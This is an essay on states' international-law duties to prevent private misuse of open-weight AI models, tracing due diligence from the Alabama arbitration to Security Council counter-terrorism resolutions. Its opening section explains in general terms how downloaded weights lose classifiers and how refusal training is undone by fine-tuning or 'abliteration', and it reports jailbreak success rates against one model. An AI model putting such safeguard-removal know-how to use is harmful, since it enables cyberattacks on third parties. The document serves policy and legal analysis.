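# State obligations to prevent non-state misuse of openly available AI models

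## Open-weight models and a state's responsibility for private acts

State obligations to prevent non-state misuse of AI are duties that governments owe one another to stop private people from doing serious harm with AI systems. A non-state actor is a person or group that does not act under the lawful authority of any state, such as a criminal gang, a terrorist cell or a lone hobbyist. Much AI regulation works through the companies that build models and sell access to them. This approach is much less effective once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because people can then misuse the model without further dealings with the developer. Under an older approach to private harm in international law, each government answers to the others for how it polices its own territory. States have already applied this approach to terrorism and to nuclear,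 chemical and biological weapons.

### What publishing the weights changes

A modern AI model is mostly a long list of numbers, which developers call weights or parameters. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly to improve the model's output. The trained weights are stored in ordinary files, and whoever has the files has the model. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in autumn 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. They take up about 5.6 terabytes, or about 1.4 terabytes with heavy compression, according to *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026). Either version fits on a single large hard drive.

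Under the usual definition, an open-weight model is open source only if it comes with an account of its training data. None of the sixteen notable open releases covered in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with one. The distinction matters little for misuse, since running a model requires its weights but not its training data.

Moonshot AI offered the same model first as a service and then as a download, which shows how a developer's control differs between the two. In late October, the company announced in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* that the model was available through its apps and its API, which lets customers' software send requests to the company's service. It promised the weights by November 4. Until it released them, Moonshot could, in principle, log requests, block them, close accounts or take the model offline. It then put the weights on Hugging Face, a website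 for sharing models. Anyone who downloaded them could run the model on machines outside Moonshot's control, and Moonshot would not learn what they did with it.

In July 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, examined a model from another Beijing company, Z.ai. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own cloud servers, without ever using Z.ai's service. A criminal could do the same, and Z.ai would have no record of it.

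Safeguards are also weaker once a developer releases a model's weights. Companies that host a model train it to decline harmful requests, screen its inputs and outputs with separate programs called classifiers, and ban abusive users. The classifiers and bans are not part of the weights, so anyone who downloads the model can run it without them. The refusal training is part of the weights, but users can undo it by training the model further or by "abliteration", an edit that removes the internal pattern behind refusals. CAISI therefore treated its tests of GLM-5.2's refusals as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

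The loss is also permanent. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute in July 2026, lists what a developer can no longer do after release: detect and disrupt misuse, repair safeguards as people find holes in them, control who has access, and withdraw the model. A court could order Hugging Face to delete a model's page, but people who had already downloaded the model would still have their copies.

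A publisher has the most influence before release, when it can still leave abilities out. China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot deliberately limited K3.1 Pro's ability to carry out cyberattacks. It is uncertain how well such a limit would survive retraining by a determined user. A publisher can also forbid harmful uses in the licence, but it cannot reliably check whether users comply.

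None of this makes publishing a model's weights wrongful in itself. AISI notes that an organization can run an open-weight model privately, without sending data to the developer, and can adapt it to a particular task. The developer cannot change or retire the copy that users are running, and outside researchers can do safety work that requires the weights. Governments that value these benefits have a reason to consider regulating use before banning publication.

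Hardware requirements still hinder some misuse. 问舟 notes that a single consumer machine cannot realistically run K3.1 Pro, so many would-be attackers would have to rent servers from firms that governments can find. But this obstacle shrinks with time. *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings from the research group Epoch AI, includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the performance that the best models had a year or less earlier.

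### How far open models trail closed ones

Chinese companies publish the strongest open-weight models. Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that K3.1 Pro, when Moonshot announced it, overtook models from Xiaomi and DeepSeek and OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra on a widely used index of AI ability. The leading American open-weight model is Amazon's Ergo, whose weights came out on December 1, 2026.

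*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest measurement of the gap between open and closed models, dated December 3. For each open model, Raschka found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached the same score on an index that puts models from different years on a common scale. K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Ergo scored 323, which put it 177 days behind. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

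The measured lag keeps growing between releases. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out, and the other 29 days have passed since then. The measure also excludes closed models that laboratories have built but not released, so the gap to the best existing model is probably larger.

Other evaluators find somewhat longer lags, especially in cybersecurity, where the risk of misuse is easiest to measure. AISI tested models on short technical tasks and on long simulated attacks, including one with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on the short tasks and just under seven on the long ones. AISI had measured lags of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a lag for Z.ai's later GLM-5.3 that is close to AISI's longer figure for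 GLM-5.2.

| Source | Date | What the comparison covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | December 2026 | General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General ability, Amazon Ergo | 177 days |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | General ability, GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber ability, GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
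| Barry | October 2026 | Cyber ability, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The lag between closed and open-weight models gives governments some warning of what open-weight models may soon be able to do. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete, working cyberattacks by itself, and gave access only to selected defenders so that they could repair software first. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 had strong abilities of the same kind by September. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but CAISI had also ranked GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Few legislatures can draft and pass a criminal statute within a lag of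 three to seven months, and treaties usually take years. Governments that wait for an ability to appear in closed models before they start making rules will tend to finish after it has spread.

### One attack, three states

In a hypothetical case, a company in state B publishes the weights of a capable model. A person in state A downloads them, removes the refusal training and uses the model to break into hospital computers in state C, where patients die. C's police cannot arrest the attacker. What can C claim against A?

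The general rules on state responsibility come from articles by the International Law Commission (2001), a body of legal experts that the UN set up to codify international law. Under the articles, a state commits an internationally wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. Conduct includes omissions, so a state can breach an obligation by failing to act. The obligations themselves come from treaties, custom and other sources, while the articles provide rules for deciding whether a state has broken one and what follows. The UN General Assembly took note of the articles in December 2001, after receiving the Commission's *Report on the work of its fifty-third session* (2001). The articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments treat many of them as customary law.

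On these facts, the attack is almost certainly not A's own act. Attribution, the legal step that treats a private person's act as the act of a state, requires more than the attacker's presence on A's soil. (Security researchers use the same word for tracing an attack to whoever carried it out.) Under Article 8 of the *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), private conduct counts as the state's when the person is in fact acting on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. If A's intelligence service had hired the attacker to do this, the attack would be A's. Open-weight models don't change that test, but they may make it harder to prove that it has been met. The sophistication of an attack used to be some evidence of a government's involvement, but it is weaker evidence when anyone can download the means.

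C could argue that A failed in due diligence, which is a state's duty to take reasonable measures against private harm that it knows or should know about. This claim is about A's own failure to act, so C does not have to show that A wanted the attack. In the classic example, a crowd storms a foreign embassy. The host government is not responsible for the crowd as such, but it is responsible if it did not take the necessary steps to protect the building. International courts and tribunals have developed this duty over a century and a half.

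In the invented case, the answer depends heavily on what A knew. C would have a strong claim if its police had sent A the address of the attacker's server a month before the deaths and A's police never opened the message. The claim would be weak if the attacker worked alone for two days and nobody noticed. With a hosted model, A might have learned of the attack from the company's records, but with a downloaded model the warning has to come from another source, such as the firm renting out the server, the victims or another government.

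A has a specific duty to legislate if it has promised, or been ordered, to make certain conduct a crime. If its parliament never acts, A is in breach from the day the deadline passes, even if nobody ever attacks C. If A has no such duty, the gap in its criminal code is not a breach in itself, although C could still cite it as evidence of poor diligence. Conversely, A might meet its duty to legislate by passing an excellent statute, but show poor diligence because its police ignore every warning.

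C might also try to hold B responsible, since the publisher is based there. The same three questions apply, but C's case against B is harder to make. The publisher is a private company, so its decision to release the model is not B's act unless B directed it. On diligence, B may have known only that the model would help some attackers among many lawful users. The rules do not require C to choose between A and B. Several states can bear responsibility in connection with the same harm, as the International Law Commission explains, but each answers for its own conduct under its own obligations.

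### What a promise can require

Lawyers distinguish obligations of conduct from obligations of result. An obligation of conduct requires a state to make a proper effort, and the state can meet it even if the harm occurs. An obligation of result requires the state to achieve a stated outcome, and sincere effort does not excuse failure. Due diligence is an obligation of conduct, since A never guaranteed that no attack would leave its territory. A duty to have a particular criminal law in force by a particular date is an obligation of result, but A can manage it because its own lawmakers control the outcome. No government could honestly promise that nobody in its territory will ever misuse a published model, which would also be an obligation of result.

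Promises also differ in their legal force. A treaty binds the states that join it. A state that breaks one must stop the breach and repair the damage, and the injured state may take countermeasures, which are steps against the wrongdoer that would otherwise be unlawful. Breaking a voluntary commitment, such as a joint statement by two presidents, has none of these legal consequences. The government loses trust and reputation, though the loss may be large or very small. States can also agree on a binding rule but limit the consequences of a breach, as the International Law Commission notes in its commentary. That option could matter to rivals who want a firm promise but fear giving each other a legal right to retaliate.

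The UN Security Council can bind a state to a rule that the state never agreed to. Chapter VII of the UN Charter empowers the Council to respond to threats to international peace, and every UN member has committed in the Charter to carry out the Council's decisions. A Chapter VII resolution can therefore impose a duty on all members without their signing or ratifying it. A paragraph in which the Council "decides" that states shall do something normally binds them, while one in which it "calls upon" them to act usually does not. Such a resolution needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member. The permanent members include China, where Moonshot is based, and the United States, where Amazon is based.

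Arms control often starts from possession. Inspectors can count missiles and weigh enriched uranium, and a government that promises to keep them out of private hands has a limited number of sites to guard. Published model weights are not confined to a limited number of sites. Copies are stored in many countries, making another costs almost nothing, and most of the people who hold them are doing nothing wrong. A government can still decide which uses are crimes, how hard its police look for them, and how quickly it answers a neighbour's warning. What can governments promise each other about private use when they cannot control possession?

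## How courts built the duty of due diligence, 1872 to 2025

No treaty defines due diligence for every purpose. Judges and arbitrators developed the duty case by case, in disputes over warships, factory smoke, sea mines, hostages, genocide, river pollution, seabed mining and greenhouse gases. Penelope Ridings, who leads the International Law Commission's current study of the subject, traces the duty to nineteenth-century disputes about wartime neutrality and the protection of foreigners and their property (*La diligence due en droit international*, 2024). The courts' underlying idea was that a state should not let people use its territory to injure other states.

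### The Alabama, 1872

Britain proclaimed its neutrality in the American Civil War on May 13, 1861. Agents of the Confederacy, the breakaway southern states, then bought ships from private British builders. American diplomats warned the British government about one of these ships, which its builders called Number 290, while it was still under construction, but the order to detain it came too late. The ship left Liverpool in 1862 and took on its guns near the Azores from two vessels sent from Britain. Renamed the *Alabama*, it destroyed dozens of American merchant ships.

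In 1871 Britain and the United States signed a treaty that put the American claims to five arbitrators in Geneva and gave them three rules to apply. The first required a neutral government to use due diligence to stop anyone in its jurisdiction from equipping a ship that the government had reasonable ground to believe would make war on a friendly power. Britain denied that this had been general international law when the claims arose, but it accepted the rules for this case. The award is therefore weaker evidence of a general duty than its fame suggests.

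In the award printed in the London Gazette on September 16, 1872, the arbitrators held that a neutral's diligence must be "in exact proportion to the risks" that its failure would create for either side in the war. Britain had not met that standard because it ignored repeated warnings, pursued the escaped *Alabama* without success, and later let the ship into its colonial ports instead of seizing it. The arbitrators also rejected the argument that British law gave the government too little power to act. A state that sees a serious danger cannot use its own weak statutes as a defence for failing to act. A colonial court in Nassau had acquitted another raider, the *Florida*, but that did not excuse Britain either.

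The arbitrators held Britain responsible for only some of the Confederate ships. The *Shenandoah* left London as a merchant vessel and became a raider only near Madeira, and all five arbitrators agreed that Britain was not at fault for letting it go. But the ship later recruited men secretly in Melbourne, where the authorities were negligent, and the arbitrators held Britain responsible, by three votes to two, for what the ship did after it left Melbourne. They cleared Britain entirely over five other cruisers. They awarded the United States $15.5 million in gold and, as the Library of Congress recounts in *The Alabama Arbitration Geneva 1872* (2023), rejected its claims for indirect damage.

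### The Trail smelter, 1938 and 1941

The next major ruling concerned a private company's peacetime operation of a smelter at Trail, British Columbia. Sulphur dioxide from the smelter drifted across the border into Washington State, where, according to UNEP, the UN's environment programme, it damaged trees, other plants, soil and crop yields. A 1935 convention sent the dispute to three arbitrators, who awarded compensation in 1938 and set out a permanent scheme for controlling the fumes in 1941.

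Both awards appear in the United Nations' *Trail smelter case* (1941). The arbitrators held that no state may use its territory, or permit others to use it, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state. They limited this principle to cases "of serious consequence" in which the victim proves the injury by "clear and convincing evidence". They let the smelter keep operating but limited its emissions according to the weather to reduce the harm.

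The arbitrators described Canada as responsible in international law for the conduct of the smelter. Taken literally, this goes further than due diligence, because Canada would be responsible for the company's conduct however carefully Canada had supervised it. But Canada had already agreed in the convention to pay for earlier damage, and the arbitrators did not have to decide how careful Canada had been. Later courts have mostly treated the case as an early example of a duty to prevent harm.

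### Corfu Channel, 1949

On October 22, 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in the Albanian waters of the Corfu Channel. Britain counted 44 dead and 42 injured. Three weeks later, its minesweepers found a newly laid minefield in the same place. Britain argued that two Yugoslav warships had laid it with Albania's help, but the evidence was not certain enough for such a grave charge. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, had to decide whether Albania was responsible for mines laid by unknown people.

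The main difficulty was proving what Albania knew. In *The Corfu Channel Case* (International Court of Justice, 1949), the judges held that control of a territory does not by itself shift the burden of proof or show that a government knew, or ought to have known, about an unlawful act there. But a government's exclusive control often stops the victim from collecting direct evidence, so the victim may rely more freely on circumstantial evidence. The inferences must still leave no room for reasonable doubt.

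Albania had kept a close watch on the channel since May 1946 and had fired towards passing British cruisers. The minelayers would have needed at least two hours, and they must have passed within about 500 metres of the coast. To test whether lookouts could have missed them, the Court's naval experts had a small motor ship sail past the Albanian coast without lights on a moonless night. From a lookout post they heard its engine at 1,800 metres and saw the ship clearly. The judges concluded that nobody could have laid the minefield without Albania's knowledge.

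Albania therefore had to warn shipping. The Court based this partly on every state's obligation "not to allow knowingly its territory to be used" for acts that violate the rights of other states. It considered the timing most favourable to Albania, with the mines laid only the night before the explosions. A general notice to all ships might then have been impossible, but Albanian lookouts reported the British squadron at about one o'clock, almost two hours before the first explosion. Albania could have sent a warning in that time but did not try.

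*Corfu Channel Case*, a comment on the judgment, reports that the Soviet judge, Krylov, dissented on this point and objected to condemning a state on probabilities. His objection is less persuasive here than it would be in most cases, because Albania was guarding a narrow strait from the heights above it, and few governments watch private activity so closely.

The Court also held that Britain had violated Albania's sovereignty by sweeping the channel for mines without permission, even though Britain argued that it needed to secure the evidence. An injured state may therefore draw inferences from the other state's conduct, but it may not enter that state's territory without permission to collect proof.

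### The Tehran embassy, 1980

The storming of an embassy is the classic example of a state's responsibility for failing to act. The Court considered such a case after militants overran the US embassy in Tehran on November 4, 1979, and took its staff hostage. It found that the militants had attacked on their own account, so the initial attack was not Iran's act, but Iran was still responsible for failing to stop it. Treaties obliged Iran to protect the embassy, and the authorities knew that the staff urgently needed help and had the means to provide it. Iranian authorities had helped end an earlier attack on the same embassy in February, which made it hard to argue in November that they could not act.

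UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, treats the Tehran case as an extension of Corfu Channel in *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace*. It finds two conditions in the earlier judgment: the state must know of the potential harm, and reasonable action must have a real possibility of preventing or reducing it. Both conditions were plainly met in Tehran.

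Once Iran's leader, Ayatollah Khomeini, had approved the occupation and declared that it would continue, the Court treated the militants as agents of the state from that point on and the occupation as Iran's own act. A government that endorses and prolongs a private crime can therefore be held responsible for the crime itself, as well as for failing to stop it.

### The 2001 articles on prevention

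In 2001, the International Law Commission finished its articles on state responsibility and also adopted articles on preventing transboundary harm from hazardous activities. The latter cover lawful activities, such as running a chemical plant, that carry a risk of significant harm across a border. The state where the activity takes place must take all appropriate measures to prevent the harm or at least minimize the risk. It must require operators to get its prior authorization, base its decision on an assessment of the risk, and notify the states that could be harmed.

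The Commission's definition of risk covers both a high probability of significant harm and a low probability of disastrous harm. A government therefore cannot dismiss a possible catastrophe merely because it is unlikely. The Institut de Droit International (2025), an association of international lawyers, has since adopted almost the same wording for environmental harm in areas that belong to no state.

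The articles apply only to harm that an activity causes through its "physical consequences". The Commission had in mind poisoned rivers and radioactive clouds, and wanted to exclude economic effects, such as those of one country's monetary policy on another. The articles apply less clearly when a product does no harm by itself but someone in another country later uses it to commit a crime. They are not a treaty, although they draw partly on customary law that binds states anyway.

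### Srebrenica, 2007

In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 7,000 Bosnian Muslim men and boys at Srebrenica. The ICJ rejected Bosnia and Herzegovina's claim that Serbia had committed genocide, because Bosnia had not shown that the killers were acting as organs of Serbia or under its instructions, direction or effective control. But the court found that Serbia had broken a separate duty under the Genocide Convention to prevent genocide.

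Because the killings took place outside Serbia, the Court considered Serbia's influence over the people likely to commit the crime rather than its control of territory. That influence depends on distance and on political, military and financial links. Serbia had strong influence but did not use it. The Court held that a state must use all means reasonably available to it to prevent the crime from the moment it learns of a serious risk, or should normally have learned of it.

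Serbia could not avoid responsibility by showing that its efforts would have failed, because several states might succeed together where each would fail alone. If each could use its own weakness as an excuse, none would have to try. But the judges did consider what Serbia's efforts would have achieved when they decided on compensation. Bosnia had not shown with enough certainty that those efforts would have averted the genocide, so the judges declared that Serbia had broken the law but awarded no money. A state harmed by private actors can therefore prove that another state was negligent and still have difficulty recovering its losses.

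### Pulp mills and seabed mining, 2010 and 2011

Argentina sued Uruguay over two pulp mills that private companies planned to build beside the river the countries share. In its 2010 judgment in *Pulp Mills*, the ICJ found that Uruguay had broken the river treaty by failing to inform and consult Argentina properly. The court did not find that Uruguay had failed to prevent pollution, because Argentina had not proved it.

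Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, quotes the judgment's most useful passage on harm by private actors. Due diligence requires appropriate rules, "a certain level of vigilance in their enforcement" and administrative control over public and private operators. The Court also held that a state must assess the environmental impact of a planned industrial activity in advance if the activity may cause significant harm across a border. Ignorance is therefore a weaker excuse, because a government that never looked for the danger may already have broken its duty.

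A year later the Seabed Disputes Chamber, part of the UN's law of the sea tribunal, gave an advisory opinion on deep-ocean mining. A private company may mine the international seabed only if a state sponsors it, and the governing authority had asked what the sponsor's obligations are. The Chamber answered that the sponsor must do its best but need not guarantee that the company will comply. Ridings (2025), in *Due Diligence in International Law*, quotes the standard: "to deploy adequate means, to exercise best possible efforts, to do the utmost". To meet it, the sponsor needs laws and administrative measures that it can enforce, and a contract with the company is not enough.

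The Chamber also said that measures diligent enough today may not be enough after new scientific or technological discoveries, and that riskier activities require more care. It generally declined to hold poorer sponsoring states to a lower standard because it feared that mining companies would otherwise register in the states with the weakest rules, much as shipowners choose flags of convenience.

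### The climate opinion, 2025

On July 23, 2025, the ICJ unanimously answered the UN General Assembly's questions about climate change. The *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (United Nations, 2025) applied the customary duty to prevent significant environmental harm to greenhouse gas emissions. The court rejected the argument that the climate treaties had displaced this duty, because it found no conflict between the treaties and the older rules and no sign that the treaties' parties meant to exclude those rules. Advisory opinions do not bind states, but courts and governments treat them as authoritative statements of the law.

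The judges treated due diligence as a set of more specific tasks. A state has to take appropriate measures, use the available science, consider international standards, assess risks, and notify and consult other states. Its obligations also depend on its capabilities. The judges called the standard for climate change "stringent" because the danger is grave and the scientific evidence is strong. Ridings welcomes this as an answer to the criticism that due diligence is too flexible to mean much. She adds that neither the ICJ nor the law of the sea tribunal, which used the same word, explained how much more a stringent standard requires than a lower one.

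*The ICJ Advisory Opinion*, by the law firm Hausfeld, explains that a state is responsible for its own failure to regulate private emissions. The judges did not treat the emissions themselves as acts of the state. The court gives the example of a state that does not pass the laws and regulations needed to limit emissions from private actors under its jurisdiction.

In the earlier cases, a government had usually failed to deal with a particular ship, factory or armed group. Climate change comes from countless private activities, most of them lawful, and no single emitter causes it. The judges held that the duty still applies, so a state can owe other states a duty to regulate a whole class of private conduct. It is uncertain how far this extends beyond the climate. Governments can measure emissions and have had decades of scientific reports on the effects, but there is much less evidence about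 most other dangers from private conduct.

### The working test

Together the rulings support a four-part test. No court has set it out in exactly this form, and the parts overlap.

| Part | What a court asks | Main rulings |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Did the government know of the danger, or should it have known? | Corfu Channel, Tehran, Bosnian Genocide |
| Capacity | Did it have the means to prevent or reduce the harm, or influence over those responsible? | Tehran, Bosnian Genocide |
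| Seriousness | How likely was the harm, and how bad would it be? | Alabama, Trail Smelter, the climate opinion |
| Reasonable measures | Did it do what a careful government would have done in that position? | Alabama, Pulp Mills, the seabed and climate opinions |

The hardest part of the test is constructive knowledge, meaning what a government should have known. In Corfu Channel the judges inferred that Albania actually knew, and based the duty on what a state allows "knowingly". Bosnian Genocide required only that a state should normally have learned of the risk. Mario Oyarzábal, a member of the International Law Commission, links this broader version to the vigilance that other states can expect of a good government. In his *Statement on the First Report on Due Diligence in International Law* (Oyarzábal, 2026), he argues that better technology raises the standard for what a state should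 know. A government that could easily detect a danger would then have less excuse for missing it.

How much a state must do also depends on how serious the danger is and how much the state knows about it. A vague report of a minor danger may warrant only a phone call, while a specific warning of a deadly attack requires immediate action. If scientists later show that an activity is more dangerous than anyone had thought, a government can fall below the standard by keeping its old rules.

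A poor state with few trained officials does not have to achieve what a rich one can, and capability is a key factor in the climate opinion. But the Alabama arbitrators did not accept weak laws as an excuse, and the Seabed Disputes Chamber worried about companies that look for weak regulators. The cases are easier to reconcile if courts distinguish between resources a state lacks and legal powers it has not created. A legislature can usually create a criminal offence at little cost, whereas a skilled police unit takes money and years of training. Oyarzábal wants courts to consider each state's abilities without making the standard completely relative, and he suggests international cooperation to help states that cannot meet it alone.

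### When a breach requires actual harm

In Bosnian Genocide, the Court held that a state must act to prevent genocide as soon as it learns of a serious risk, but breaches this duty only if genocide actually occurs. If Serbia had done nothing and the killers had changed their minds, it would not have broken the duty. The Court relied on the Commission's articles on state responsibility, which say that a state breaches an obligation to prevent an event when the event happens.

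A state can breach a duty to legislate even if no harm follows. The Genocide Convention, for example, also requires states to pass the laws needed to punish genocide. Other governments can detect a breach by reading a state's statutes, without waiting for a massacre and then arguing about what officials knew. Similarly, Uruguay broke its duty to inform and consult even though Argentina could not prove pollution.

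The climate opinion may have weakened the limit. *An advisory opinion of the ICJ* (Loyens & Loeff) reads the Court as saying that failing to adopt or implement measures to cut emissions is itself a wrongful act, as is failing to exercise due diligence. The judges also said that the line between obligations of conduct and obligations of result is not impermeable. But climate damage was already under way, so they did not have to decide whether a careless government breaks the law if no harm results.

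Treaty drafters can settle in advance whether a state is liable only once damage has occurred. The Law of the Sea Convention makes a sponsoring state liable only if its failure to meet its obligations causes damage. The Seabed Disputes Chamber noted that this differs from customary law, under which a state can be responsible without any material damage. Governments that want to be able to complain before a disaster should therefore include specific duties to legislate, inspect or report in the treaty. If it contains only a general promise to prevent harm, they may have no claim until harm has occurred.

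### A general duty, or a standard inside other rules?

Lawyers still disagree about what kind of rule due diligence is. Some treat it as a free-standing duty that every state owes for harmful activity in its territory. Others treat it only as a standard for judging how well a state has carried out some other obligation. UNIDIR lists a third view, that it is a general principle of international law. The answer matters most for new kinds of harm, because a free-standing duty applies to them immediately. Without one, an injured state must first find a particular rule that covers its case.

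Corfu Channel provides the best argument for a general duty. The existing treaty on naval mines applied only in wartime, so the judges relied on "general and well-recognized principles" and wrote of an obligation of every state. Ridings connects this reasoning to the nature of sovereignty. In the *Island of Palmas* arbitration of 1928, Max Huber reasoned that a state's exclusive right to its territory brings a duty to protect other states' rights there. Since no other government may police that territory, the victim depends on the state that can. The same reasoning applies whether the harm comes from a ship or from smoke, and many states now apply it to cyberspace.

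Opponents can answer that the courts nearly always had a more specific rule. In the Alabama case the rule came from the Treaty of Washington, in Tehran from the treaties on diplomatic and consular relations, and in Bosnian Genocide from the Genocide Convention. Even in Corfu Channel the parties barely argued about the general principle, because Albania's lawyer conceded that Albania would be responsible if it had known of the mines in time to give a warning. In Bosnian Genocide the Court expressly declined to decide whether states have a general duty, outside particular treaties, to prevent others' violations of international law. The general duty is also vague, since it protects the "rights of other States" and Ridings herself asks which rights those are.

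The climate opinion has not ended the dispute. In a later lecture, Ridings asked whether the Court had allowed for a general duty not to harm the rights and interests of other states, or had kept due diligence as a standard attached to other obligations. Oyarzábal has suggested a compromise in which the duty to prevent significant environmental harm would apply a broad rule against harming other states to one field, and due diligence would measure whether a state had done enough. He also warns against copying environmental law into fields where it fits badly. The International Law Association, a private body of lawyers, set up a study group on due diligence that published its *First Report* in 2014 (International Law Association). According to Oyarzábal, the group stopped work because it could not find a method that suited every field.

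The cases support a narrow general duty better than a broad one. There is good authority that a state must take reasonable steps when it knows that someone is using its territory to violate another state's rights and it has the means to respond. It is less certain that every state must look for unknown dangers, or regulate a whole industry in advance, without a specific rule requiring it. Most authority for these wider duties comes from environmental law and particular treaties. The International Law Commission may clarify this. It took up the topic in 2025 and received Ridings's first report in 2026, but the United Nations' *Analytical Guide to the Work of the International Law Commission* (2026) still lists the final outcome as work in progress.

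Even the broad version of the duty leaves much to each government's discretion. The Alabama arbitrators held that Britain's laws did not excuse its failure, but they did not specify what laws it should have had, and no later ruling listed private acts that states must criminalize. In 2001 the UN Security Council began to issue such lists.

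## The Security Council orders states to criminalize private conduct, 2001 to 2004

Seventeen days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Security Council ordered every UN member to change its criminal law. The Council's earlier binding orders had dealt with particular governments or conflicts. Rosand's *Security Council Resolution 1373, the Counter-Terrorism Committee, and the Fight Against Terrorism* (2003) quotes the lawyer Paul Szasz, who wrote that the Council "broke new ground" by ordering all states to act in a context "not limited to disciplining a particular country". In April 2004 the Council issued a similar order covering nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. These two resolutions are the main precedents for a worldwide duty to criminalize dangerous private uses of AI.

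### How a treaty on terrorist money came to bind everyone

The Council took much of the first resolution from an existing treaty. The United Nations' *International Convention for the Suppression of the Financing of Terrorism* (1999) makes it an offence to wilfully provide or collect money with the intention that it be used for a terrorist attack, or knowing that it will be. Prosecutors do not have to show that anyone spent the money on an attack. Article 4 requires each party to make this a crime with suitably grave penalties, and Article 8 requires it to find and freeze the money. But in September 2001 the convention was not yet in force because too few states had joined it. Rosand notes that only Botswana and the United Kingdom then belonged to all twelve UN treaties on terrorism.

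The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1373* (2001) imposed several of the convention's duties on every state at once. Paragraph 1 orders all states to criminalize the wilful funding of terrorist acts, in wording close to the convention's, and to freeze terrorists' assets without delay. Paragraph 2 requires states to deny terrorists safe haven and to treat planning, preparing and supporting terrorist acts as serious crimes. The Council adopted the resolution unanimously and asked every state to report on its progress within 90 days, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Wide-Ranging Anti-Terrorism Resolution* (2001).

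The Council adopted the convention's duty to criminalize but left out many of the limits that diplomats had negotiated along with it. Most of the convention does not apply to a crime confined to one country and its own nationals. Under the convention, a detained suspect may contact his own government and must receive fair treatment. A state may refuse extradition if it has substantial grounds for believing that the requesting state wants to punish the person for religion, ethnic origin or political opinion.

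### A crime without a definition

The Council also left out the convention's definition, and Resolution 1373 refers only to "terrorist acts". The convention covers offences under nine earlier treaties and any other act intended to kill or seriously injure civilians in order to intimidate a population or pressure a government. Rosand explains that the resolution's sponsors wanted it to pass quickly, and that an argument over the definition had already held up a broader treaty in the General Assembly.

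Each state therefore wrote its own definition of terrorism. Most had no specific terrorism offences before September 2001, according to GlobaLex's *Defining Terrorism in International Law*, and the definitions they have adopted since differ widely. In a review reproduced by the Atlas of Torture, the UN human rights office examined some of the early reports under Resolution 1373 and found that certain states had included non-violent activities in their definitions. Just Security's *An Undefined Defining Moment* says that neither the Council nor its counter-terrorism committee has ever publicly questioned a state's decision about what counts as terrorism. It quotes a UN expert on the "systemic domestic exploitation" of counter-terrorism rules to repress people. Some governments have cited the resolution to justify this repression.

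The missing definition also made it harder for police and courts in different countries to work together. Many extradition treaties require dual criminality, meaning the conduct must be a crime in both countries. If one state's definition of terrorism is narrower than another's, a suspect may avoid both extradition and trial, as Global Observatory's *The Legal Black Hole in United Nations Counterterrorism* (2021) points out. The Council described terrorism more precisely in Resolution 1566 of October 2004 but did not order states to adopt the description. A later Global Observatory article treats it as a stopgap.

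Governments have been trying to define terrorism for almost a century, according to ACHRS's *Human Rights Council defining terrorism to respect and protect human rights* (2026). Ben Saul, the UN's expert on human rights and counter-terrorism, recommended a new definition in January 2026. Fuhrer's *When Fighting Terror Threatens Human Rights* (2026) reports that delegations at the Human Rights Council broadly agreed in March that they needed one.

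A duty to criminalize "malicious use of AI" could be abused in the same way. A government could outlaw AI-written satire about its president and claim to have complied, while still having no law against using a model to design a nerve agent. The 1999 convention offers a better pattern because it specifies the conduct, the state of mind and the harm.

### The Khan network and the gap in the weapons treaties

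President George W. Bush asked the Council in September 2003 for a resolution against the spread of weapons of mass destruction. The request became more urgent in February 2004, when Abdul Qadeer Khan, known as the father of Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme, confessed on television to selling nuclear technology. RFE/RL reported that Pakistan had admitted his involvement in an international network that sold nuclear parts to North Korea and Libya. The network used private companies and middlemen in several countries, some of which had weak export laws.

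Khan was an unusual non-state actor because he had run a government laboratory and his customers were governments. At the UN Security Council's *4950th meeting* (2004), held on April 22, Pakistan's ambassador said states that wanted such weapons had often used private dealers. India's ambassador warned that a state could not escape accountability by describing proliferation as private enterprise. Both points matter for AI because a government that wants a deniable attack also has reason to leave it to private people.

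Supporters of the resolution argued that the existing treaties left a gap because they were addressed to states and did not deal adequately with terrorists and smugglers. Pakistan disagreed, saying that the treaties on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons already required most of the legislation. The three treaties differ a great deal in the legislation they require.

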